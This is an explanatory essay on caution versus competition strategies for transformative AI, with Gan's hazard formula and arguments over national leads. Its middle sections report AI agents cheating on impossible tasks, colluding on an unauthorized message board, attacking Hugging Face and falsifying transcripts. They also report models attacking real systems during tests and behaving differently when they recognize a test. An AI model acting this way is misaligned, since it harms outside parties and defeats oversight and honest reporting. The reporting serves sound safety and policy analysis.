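# Caution or competition: two strategic frames for governing transformative AI

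## What are the caution frame and the competition frame?

The caution frame and the competition frame are two ways of thinking about how to handle transformative AI, which is AI that could change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In the caution frame, the outcome depends mostly on how fast and how carefully people build such AI. In the competition frame, it depends mostly on who builds it and benefits from it first. People who start from different frames often want different, and sometimes opposite, things from governments and AI companies.

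Holden Karnofsky named both frames in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He was then helping to lead the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. If he was right, people alive today could affect a vast number of later lives, but he found it hard to say which actions would help and which would hurt. He used "caution" for the worry that developers will be too hasty or reckless, and "competition" for the question of which governments and companies will be ahead when AI sets off an explosion of new technology.

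### The basic concepts

Karnofsky had introduced the term "transformative AI" five years earlier, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). His rough definition was AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed test, which an AI system can pass in any of three ways:

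- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It can do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The definition concerns effects on the world, so it is looser than "artificial general intelligence" (a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can) or "superintelligence" (an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain). A system that was brilliant at designing experiments but poor at most other things could still qualify. This looseness also makes the definition vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticized the comparison with the industrial revolution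 because nobody had made clear what a comparable change would look like. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

In his essay on the two frames, Karnofsky mostly has in mind one kind of transformative AI, which *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* calls PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". PASTA could be one system or many that together do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The number of human minds currently limits the supply of new ideas, and that number grows slowly. AI systems that do research could copy themselves, and more of them would produce more ideas, including ideas for making more and better AI researchers, which would then produce still more ideas.

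Part of this loop already exists. Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, means that AI does a growing share of the research that produces the next, stronger AI. Some organizations use the term more narrowly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) applies it only to full automation, with no human intervention needed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines it similarly and adds, "We are not there yet." But Anthropic also reported that, as of May, its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase.

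The best outside evidence on the pace comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. Scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR credited AI with most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. People still direct the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda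 or designs its own successors.

People disagree about how much alarm using AI to improve AI deserves. In *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, an OpenAI employee uses "weak recursion" to mean that a technology is a key input to its own production. He regards using AI to improve AI as a longstanding practice in the field, and wants laws against the narrower practice of letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight.

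Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The worry arises from how developers make modern AI. They train a neural network by trial and error, strengthening whatever connections led to good scores, rather than writing out its goals line by line. They end up with a vast set of numbers whose workings they can mostly only guess at. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that gets a good score in training whenever it gains control of more electric power, because advancing technology and making money often have that result. The system might come to seek electric power for its own sake, and nobody would notice until the system was quite powerful. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced many who care more about status or enjoyment.

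In 2021 this was largely an argument about future systems. METR has since examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge. That is far short of the takeover Karnofsky feared, but it makes the idea of unintended goals much less speculative.

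In the competition frame, a frontier developer is a company or state project building the most capable AI of its time, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are now. The leader is the country or developer with the most capable AI, and the follower is the nearest one behind it. The lead is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. If the lead is six months, the follower's AI is as capable today as the leader's was six months ago.

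In most industries a six-month lead would be a modest advantage, but with AI that automates research it might be decisive. Karnofsky suggests in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* that being first by "a few months" could amount to a lead of several centuries in science and technology. For example, if AI made a century of ordinary progress every month, a follower three months behind would face a rival with technology three centuries ahead. Progress might never be that fast, and a slower pace would shrink the advantage in proportion.

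Such an advantage would matter most if the winner could make it permanent. Lock-in is when advanced technology makes a state of affairs, such as one regime's rule, very hard to reverse. Many past rulers wanted to keep things as they were forever, but they failed because they died, because new generations with other values replaced the old, because no government could watch everything, and because droughts and shortages upset their plans. Karnofsky argues that sufficiently advanced technology could weaken or remove each of these obstacles. He is less sure about rivalry between societies, since even a government with total control at home can be attacked from outside. That rivalry might also end if one power came to dominate, or if the major powers divided up territory and kept to the agreement. He presents lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument and is "far from confident" in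 his thinking about it. He thinks most of the argument holds without it, because this century could still be humanity's last chance to shape the move to a world that humans no longer run.

### Four transitions, from worst to best

What would the world move to? Besides misaligned AI, Karnofsky often discusses "digital people", which in the Cold Takes series are human minds that run on computers, for instance after someone has copied or uploaded them. He expects that either might become the main force in world events, and in the essay on the two frames he ranks four ways for the change to happen. From worst to best, they are:

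1. Misaligned AI. AI systems with objectives of their own expand through space in pursuit of them, and push humans aside or drive them extinct.
2. Adversarial technological maturity. Very advanced technology already exists, and rival coalitions struggle for control with it. Each is under pressure to expand and multiply as fast as it can. The struggle could end in war, or in one person or regime ruling permanently over much of the galaxy.
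3. Negotiation and governance. Countries see that struggle coming and agree on rules beforehand. Each might, for example, have the right to create a certain number of digital people, with human rights protections, within a limited region of space.
4. Reflection. The world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out together what future they want. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a period the "Long Reflection".

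Karnofsky's main argument for caution rests on this ranking. Haste makes both bad transitions more likely, because it leaves less time to learn how to keep AI aligned and rewards whoever deploys it most aggressively. The two good transitions require rivals to trust each other and have time to talk before anyone does something irreversible. A slower, more careful approach therefore seems to help at every step of the ranking.

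Someone who prefers the competition frame could object that the list has no entry for "the wrong country wins". Permanent dictatorship appears only as one way adversarial technological maturity might end. A fairly decent government that wins early and then behaves well does not appear, although Karnofsky allows that there are probably other transitions he has not named. Negotiation also covers a wide range of outcomes. He grants that some possible settlements would be much more just than others, and who negotiates from the stronger position would presumably affect which one the world gets.

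The ranking also orders the four transitions by how bad they are, not how likely. Someone who thinks misaligned AI would be the worst outcome, but puts its probability at one in a thousand, can accept the whole order and still spend most of their effort on who leads AI development. Karnofsky says in a footnote that the order may have exceptions, since some versions of adversarial technological maturity could be worse than misaligned AI, for example if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

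### A strategy before, a situation after

The competition frame is easy to confuse with adversarial technological maturity, since both involve rivals trying to outdo each other. The competition frame is a strategy that people adopt before advanced AI exists, while adversarial technological maturity is a situation the world might end up in afterwards, whether or not anyone wanted it.

Following the competition frame does not have to lead to adversarial technological maturity. Karnofsky imagines a government that adopts the frame, develops advanced AI long before anyone else, and then makes a series of good decisions that prevent a struggle among rival coalitions. He also accepts that competing badly could make such a struggle more likely. Supporters of the frame can agree that adversarial technological maturity would be terrible and still argue that a clear early winner is the best protection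 against it. To refute the frame, a critic has to show that trying to win makes the struggle more likely.

### How far apart are the frames?

Karnofsky leans toward caution and fears that people will overrate competition by default. Still, he says he puts "serious weight on both frames" and is quite uncertain which is more important and helpful, "if either is". He calls the division between them a simplification and says that many people, including him, find something right in both.

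He adds that either frame can imply actions people normally associate with the other. Someone who fears misaligned AI above all might still want one country to hurry now, to gain a clear enough lead that it can slow down later and take care over the dangerous stages. A government that cares only about staying ahead might support a worldwide slowdown if it would preserve that government's lead.

Inferring a person's frame from their position on a policy is therefore risky. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for all frontier developers to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and US President Donald Trump disagreed, as The Indian Express reported. The supporters may have been worried about safety, but a developer near the front might also welcome a slowdown that kept others from overtaking it.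 An opponent might simply think the dangers are small.

The frames differ more reliably in the questions they lead people to ask. Suppose a government is deciding whether to fund a national AI program that would reach transformative AI two years sooner. An adviser focused on caution will ask how much safety research those two years would have allowed, whether other countries would speed up in response, and whether anyone could halt the program if tests went badly. An adviser focused on competition will ask who would get there first without the program, and what that country or company would do with its power. The second adviser should also ask whether their own government would do any better. When Karnofsky considered which governments were least likely to use advanced technology to entrench one group's power, he could not name any he felt great about.

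The two advisers would respond differently to the same news. If the main rival abandoned its program, the competitive case for funding would be much weaker, but the worry about building AI too fast would remain. Proof that alignment was easy would remove much of the cautious adviser's objection but would have little bearing on who was ahead, which is the other adviser's concern. A third adviser might recommend funding the program to gain time for caution later. That plan works only if the program produces a real lead and the government is then willing to use that lead to go slowly.

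## Why might the speed and care of development decide the outcome?

Karnofsky's ranking gives a reason to fear haste, but it does not show that slowing down would help. That takes a longer argument, with four premises:

1. Advanced AI may be misaligned.
2. If it is, everyone loses, whoever built it.
3. Haste makes misalignment more likely.
4. Developers would use extra time to make it less likely.

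The argument needs all four. If developers would waste the extra time, for example, slowing down would only postpone a catastrophe. Many people who oppose slowing down object only that misaligned AI is too unlikely to worry about. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* asks what they would think of slowing down if they changed their minds about the danger.

### Evidence of misalignment

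The best-documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well they could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents facing them started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered one another, set up a message board without permission, and eventually attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they recognized that this went beyond their assigned tasks.

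Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours they found a way to produce the piece of data that proved success on any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. They succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

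These agents fit the definition of misaligned AI. OpenAI wanted them to exploit the software in a particular way, but they pursued a passing score by other means. Karnofsky imagines a similar case, in which a system comes to seek electric power because power had helped it score well. It is worrying that hundreds of agents attacked another organization for a goal as seemingly harmless as passing a test, even though METR's findings do not suggest that they wanted power over people.

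METR's account has gaps. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and some of the agents' communication is missing from the data. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One investigator was nevertheless alarmed, and in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

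Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Careless testing may explain these incidents better than misalignment does, because a model that attacks a real system while believing it is simulated has made a mistake but doesn't necessarily have a bad goal. A critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says Anthropic once offered Congress a similar explanation and later retreated from it.

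The explanation works less well for Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that attacked a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it in July. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute found the model carried on even when testers told it that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. Anthropic reran the episode from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the reruns, while three other models did so in 0–13% under similar conditions. The original attack failed, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses on released models. Still, if models behave this differently in similar tests, the tests cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison also suggests that developers can build models much less prone to attacking real targets.

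Incidents of misalignment do not show how likely misalignment is to end in catastrophe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic tried to judge that likelihood for its own models. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

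Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this reasoning for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's case fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

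This finding matters for the caution argument because, if limited capability is keeping the risk low, each stronger model removes some of that protection, and faster progress removes it sooner. If alignment training were keeping the risk low instead, fast progress might be safe for as long as the training kept working.

Even people who take AI risk seriously may not want a general slowdown. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) favors narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks over broad restrictions based on hypothetical ones. The incidents of 2026 make unintended behavior much less hypothetical, but it still takes a good deal of extrapolation to get from cheating on a test to overpowering humanity. Waiting for measurements only helps if they are reliable, which is in doubt. Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that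 Anthropic acknowledges its models may recognize tests more often than researchers realize and behave differently in them. A model could therefore pass a safety test only because it recognized the test.

### Would everyone lose?

A developer that loses control of its AI can't expect to benefit from it the way a country can from building a better missile, because the AI is no longer working for the developer. OpenAI's agents attacked an outside organization, and OpenAI later disclosed that agents had also compromised some of the company's own infrastructure.

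Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6–12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and more if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

Damage on that scale would hurt people almost everywhere, but not equally, and most countries would probably recover. Everyone loses only in a catastrophe so large that nobody could gain from it. Even then, who builds the AI may affect how likely the catastrophe is. If one developer is much more careful than its rivals, everyone has an interest in that developer being first, so part of the competition frame still applies.

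### Why haste might raise the risk

Learning from a misbehaving model can be slow, because people have to notice the misbehavior, find its cause and test a remedy. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not discover it until August. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack more than six weeks after the attack began. It has since called for investigations that trace bad behavior to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedy would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

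The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October. At that rate, a developer could train one or two successors to a misbehaving model before anyone knew why it misbehaved, and the successors might have the same problem.

The gap could widen as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Staff using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, which are weak evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's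 own early warning threshold. Amodei's two reasons for slowing down are the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building AI, which he fears could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems if left unchecked.

AI could speed up safety research as well as capabilities research. If both went twice as fast, developers might learn as much about each generation of models as they do now. Faster development raises the risk if safety work falls behind, and some safety work is hard to speed up. The Hugging Face investigators had to visit OpenAI three times, partly because they needed clearer or more complete data. AI may not do much to shorten such delays, because they come from people and institutions.

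### What would developers do with the extra time?

Amodei says this was always the question about slowing down, and that it had no good answer in 2023, when critics of the AI companies first proposed a pause. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to align advanced AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 have all these abilities, so researchers can study the problems directly.

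Amodei believes that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them even one or two more years before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment. He wants developers to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he does not mean a halt to training. This is part of a three-step plan that begins with his own company. Slowing down would also give the public more time to decide how it wants people to use AI.

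Amodei's comparison with bacteria could also count against him. If the models of 2023 were too unlike those of 2026 to be worth studying, the models of 2026 may be too unlike the far more powerful systems he worries about. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its risk assessment, that capabilities and behavior might change suddenly with scale. Amodei would presumably reply that deception and cheating have already appeared, and that an imperfect example is much better than none. That seems a good reason to study current models, but it does not show that one or two years of study would be enough.

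Some people suspect that alignment would take far longer. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* discusses whether aligning superintelligence needs 10–30 years of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before, so adding researchers or AI cannot speed it up. Its author considers 15% about the lowest reasonable probability that alignment requires a pause of that length. If alignment is that hard, two extra years might improve the odds a little but would mostly postpone the problem.

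Others doubt that developers would use the extra time well. In thezvi's account, Nathan Calvin pointed out that Anthropic was devoting enormous computing power to speeding up AI research, and that its revised safety policy had dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei answered that this use of computing power was ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and that the company needed a flexible policy. Both may be right, because a company can sincerely want more time for safety and still have strong reasons to use it for something else. The case for delay is therefore stronger if someone can check how developers use the time.

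### When does delay lower the risk?

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has a formula that helps to answer this:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

Its parts are:

- **λ**, the hazard: the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.
- **F**, capability. It runs from 0, for AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.
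- **h(F)**, the state hazard: the monthly danger of having a model of capability F in use.
- **k(F)·dF/dt**, the step hazard: the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Here dF/dt is the speed at which capability rises, and k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained.
- **S**, safety knowledge. As S grows, e^(−S) shrinks, and both kinds of hazard shrink with it.

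The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over time, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

In Gan's main example, safety research adds about 0.086 to S each month, or 1.03 in a year. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. For example, a monthly hazard of 10% would fall to 3.6%.

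Suppose developers go from F = 0 to F = 1 at full speed. In the example, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, so H is about 1.39. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months, when AI is most capable and progress is fastest. If developers instead wait a year at the start and keep doing safety research, the hazard after the wait falls from 1.39 to about 0.49. The wait itself adds a little under 0.02, because the first model is not perfectly safe. The total is 0.51, which corresponds to a 40% probability of catastrophe.

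All of this benefit comes from learning. Going slowly does not by itself reduce the total step hazard, because a developer that takes twice as long faces half the hazard each month for twice as many months. It also increases the total state hazard, because each model is in use for longer. If researchers learned nothing in the year's wait, and computing power did not grow, H would rise by about 0.03 and the probability of catastrophe would go from 75% to nearly 76%. In Gan's calibration, nobody would choose to slow down if safety researchers learned nothing.

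The timing of the delay also matters. One more month of safety research removes about 8% of all the hazard still ahead but adds another month of the current model's state hazard. At the start of the example, the extra month removes about 0.11 and adds about 0.002, so the delay is well worth it. Near the end, the current model is much more dangerous and less hazard remains to be removed, so another month might do more harm than good.

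This is in tension with Amodei's point about 2023. Waiting is safest while models are weak, but researchers may learn little from weak models. Gan's general formula allows for this because the rate of safety learning can depend on capability, though he holds it constant in the example. The best time to slow down would be when models are capable enough to study but not yet very dangerous to keep. Amodei in effect argues that this time has come, and METR's finding that limited capability still keeps the risk low gives him some support.

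Gan's numbers are illustrative, not measured. He took the 75% and the 40% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 40% was the risk under government limits on each company. He then chose the rate of safety learning so that a one-year pause would also bring the risk down to 40%. The 0.36 is therefore not evidence that a pause would work so well, because Gan built that assumption in. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), keeps the proportional cut in cumulative hazard, varies the starting risk, and finds less to gain from waiting when that risk is lower. A pause that cuts a 75% risk to 40% would cut a 25% risk to about 10%, and a 5% risk to about 2%.

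The doubts about extra time make a large difference in the formula too. If researchers need twenty years to learn what Gan assumes they learn in one, a one-year pause would cut later hazard by only about 5%. What developers do with a pause could also matter as much as how long it lasts. Gan assumes that they put just 5% of their computing power into safety. If they also used the 50% that they normally spend on capability research for safety during the pause, his equations imply that they would learn about 2.2 times as fast, and a one-year pause would cut later hazard to about 11% of its former level.

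### Would computing power build up during a pause?

A common objection to a pause is that companies would keep buying chips while it lasted, then use them all at once when it ended. Capability would jump, and people would have less time to react than they would have had without the pause. People usually call this stock of unused computing power an overhang.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that pauses for a year restarts with four times as much. Because returns to extra computing power diminish, capability research restarts at about twice its former speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another companion paper, calculates that such a pause, surprisingly, lowers the risk even when researchers learn nothing during it. Waiting adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard, but the developer then passes through the later, more dangerous levels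 faster and avoids 0.201 of state hazard. On balance, this would lower a 75% probability of catastrophe to about 70%.

The result depends on how much danger speed adds. The paper assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so doubling the speed doubles the danger per month but halves the number of months. People who worry about an overhang think danger increases more than proportionally with speed. When capability rises very quickly, testers may miss warning signs they would have caught at a slower pace, and a developer may pass a level at which it would otherwise have stopped.

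If step hazard rises with the square of speed, a developer moving twice as fast would run twice the total step hazard over the same ground. A year of safety learning at Gan's rate would still more than make up for this, because it would cut the hazard to 0.36 of its earlier level, and twice that is about 0.7. But if researchers learned less than about two thirds as much as Gan assumes, the jump could add more hazard than the learning removed.

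Limiting speed after the pause would help prevent the jump. Slowing down without stopping would too, but growing computing power makes that harder. In Gan's example, a developer that cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its computing power takes about 22 months instead of 18. To keep the computing power used for that research constant, it would have to cut the share to a quarter of its previous level every year.

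## Why might it matter most who benefits first?

If developers do keep control of advanced AI, somebody will have the use of it, and the competition frame starts from the question of who that will be. The argument has four premises:

1. The first country or company to build transformative AI will gain a large advantage over the others.
2. It can turn that advantage into lasting power.
3. The possible winners differ greatly in what they would do with such power.
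4. The winner will control its AI.

If the winner's advantage were small or brief, the losers could catch up. If every likely winner would behave in much the same way, it would hardly matter which one won. If the winner could not control its AI, no person or country would have won.

### The advocates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of this argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, and thought they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argued that a country a couple of years ahead could then defeat any rival without heavy losses, and that a dictator who won might rule forever. He wanted the United States and its allies to build this AI first and use their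 lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

A year later the US government was using similar language. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), which has "Winning the Race" on its cover, called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". The plan described a more ordinary prize than Aschenbrenner did, saying that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. It also compared AI to the space race, which is an odd precedent for lasting power because the Soviet Union remained a superpower for two decades after Americans landed on the moon.

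Amodei wants frontier developers to slow down, but he is also one of the strongest advocates of a lead for democracies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacturing, intelligence, and so on. He thinks a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and gradually attracts other countries, ideally all of them.

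Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents a choice between two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its export controls on chips, American models are 12–24 months ahead by 2028, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage in some areas by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad. Anthropic would profit from some of the policies it recommends, such as stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. This does not make its argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check it carefully.

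### How a short lead could become a wide one

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a small initial lead in AI might compound into a much larger one. Recursive self-improvement could cause this even if the leader stays the same number of months ahead, because each month would bring more progress.

Suppose the leader's AI research program doubles its output every month for a year, then slows to one doubling a year. A follower takes the same path, always three months behind. For the nine months when both are doubling monthly, the leader's output is eight times the follower's. But three months after the leader slows down, the follower has finished its own year of monthly doubling, and the leader's output is only about 1.2 times as large.

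A three-month lead could matter enormously for a while and then hardly at all. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use it before the follower caught up, perhaps by sabotaging the follower's data centers or by building factories and weapons so quickly that the follower could never match them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a country or company could make a temporary advantage permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited.

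More computing power could also lengthen the leader's lead. Anthropic argues that a company with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to get more out of each chip. This cycle speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

But followers have advantages too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption that an early lead lasts, and gives dramatic improvement in computational efficiency as perhaps the most important reason. If the same performance needs fewer chips each year, a shortage of chips holds a follower back for less time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a follower can train on the leader's model outputs or steal the model. They place AI companies at about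 level two or three on a five-level security scale, where a company at the top level can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. They think it very unlikely that quick fixes over a few months could get these companies to level four or five.

Aschenbrenner also thought that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories, given their security at the time, steal a copy of an automated AI researcher, and run its own intelligence explosion with less caution. By his account, being first would be worth very little to a country that could not guard its models.

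The greatest uncertainty is whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. If it does, the leader slows down and others narrow the gap. The recent acceleration at Anthropic slightly supports the advocates' case. But a few months of rapid growth may not continue for years, and their case depends on it lasting long enough for the leader to turn better research into power.

### Ahead in what?

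In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that people who talk about leading in AI rarely say what they mean. A country can lead in frontier models, cyberattack, cyberdefense, robotics, manufacturing, energy or the use of AI in ordinary institutions, and one country need not lead in all of them. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories and hospitals. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. He accepts that a country would have a serious advantage if it could launch cyberattacks that its rival could neither detect nor recover from, whatever its place on a leaderboard.

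Anthropic had published the best reply four months earlier. In it, Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and each country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. It ranks capability first because better models also help with adoption and distribution. But it accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster and more widely.

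This answers Bauschard's demand for a definition, but it also makes it less important to build the best model first. China might be the first to benefit from transformative AI even if the United States builds it first. Both governments seem aware of this. The White House identified slow adoption, especially in large organizations, as the bottleneck to AI's full potential. According to JPMorganChase, US strategy remains concentrated on the most advanced models and hardware, while China's strategy increasingly emphasizes wide deployment and cheap models that are good enough.

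The difficulty is clearest in military power. Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons 20–30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000–50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

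The example is good evidence that better technology can beat larger numbers, but the coalition had already built its better weapons and trained people to use them. As Bauschard points out, a country whose AI has just designed a revolutionary drone still needs minerals, factories, energy and trained units. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who drew on the history of other general-purpose technologies and doubted that countries could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Aschenbrenner expected robots to overcome industrial limits by building more robot factories, but he also observed that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. If industry is the limit, the follower might turn its AI into weapons faster than the leader.

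Software has fewer such limits. Anthropic thinks a government could start using a new capability for finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms within weeks. For example, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, China's government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Chhabra puts the current US lead at six to nine months. That is long enough to gain an advantage in repairing or exploiting software, though such an advantage falls far short of world domination.

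### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to achieve complete world domination. Some writers also require that the holder could keep this position indefinitely.

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle. Even a country with far worse technology can deter an attack if it can destroy the attacker's cities afterwards. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could overcome this. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of tiny drones might disable the weapons, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists another claim made by people who expect a decisive advantage, that cyberattacks could completely disable a rival's ability to retaliate.

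The attacker would need to be almost certain of success, though. In an interview summarized by Luisa Rodriguez, two guests argue that AI may make such attacks more capable, but that near-certainty would remain extremely hard to reach because nobody can rehearse a first strike on the actual target. They think even a 95% effective strike would not change the stakes. Against 400 warheads, for example, it would leave 20. A cyberattack on the networks connecting leaders to their weapons may be the most plausible method, but the attacker could not test that on the real networks either.

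Aschenbrenner could answer that a superintelligence might find a method nobody has thought of. Even then, a government would have to trust the method enough to risk its cities on it. A lead could bring great military benefits well before it justified that risk.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence to the atomic bomb, as Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes. The bomb's history is a rare test of whether a large lead becomes lasting power. The United States tested its first nuclear weapon on July 16, 1945, and was the only country with the bomb for just over four years, until the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949.

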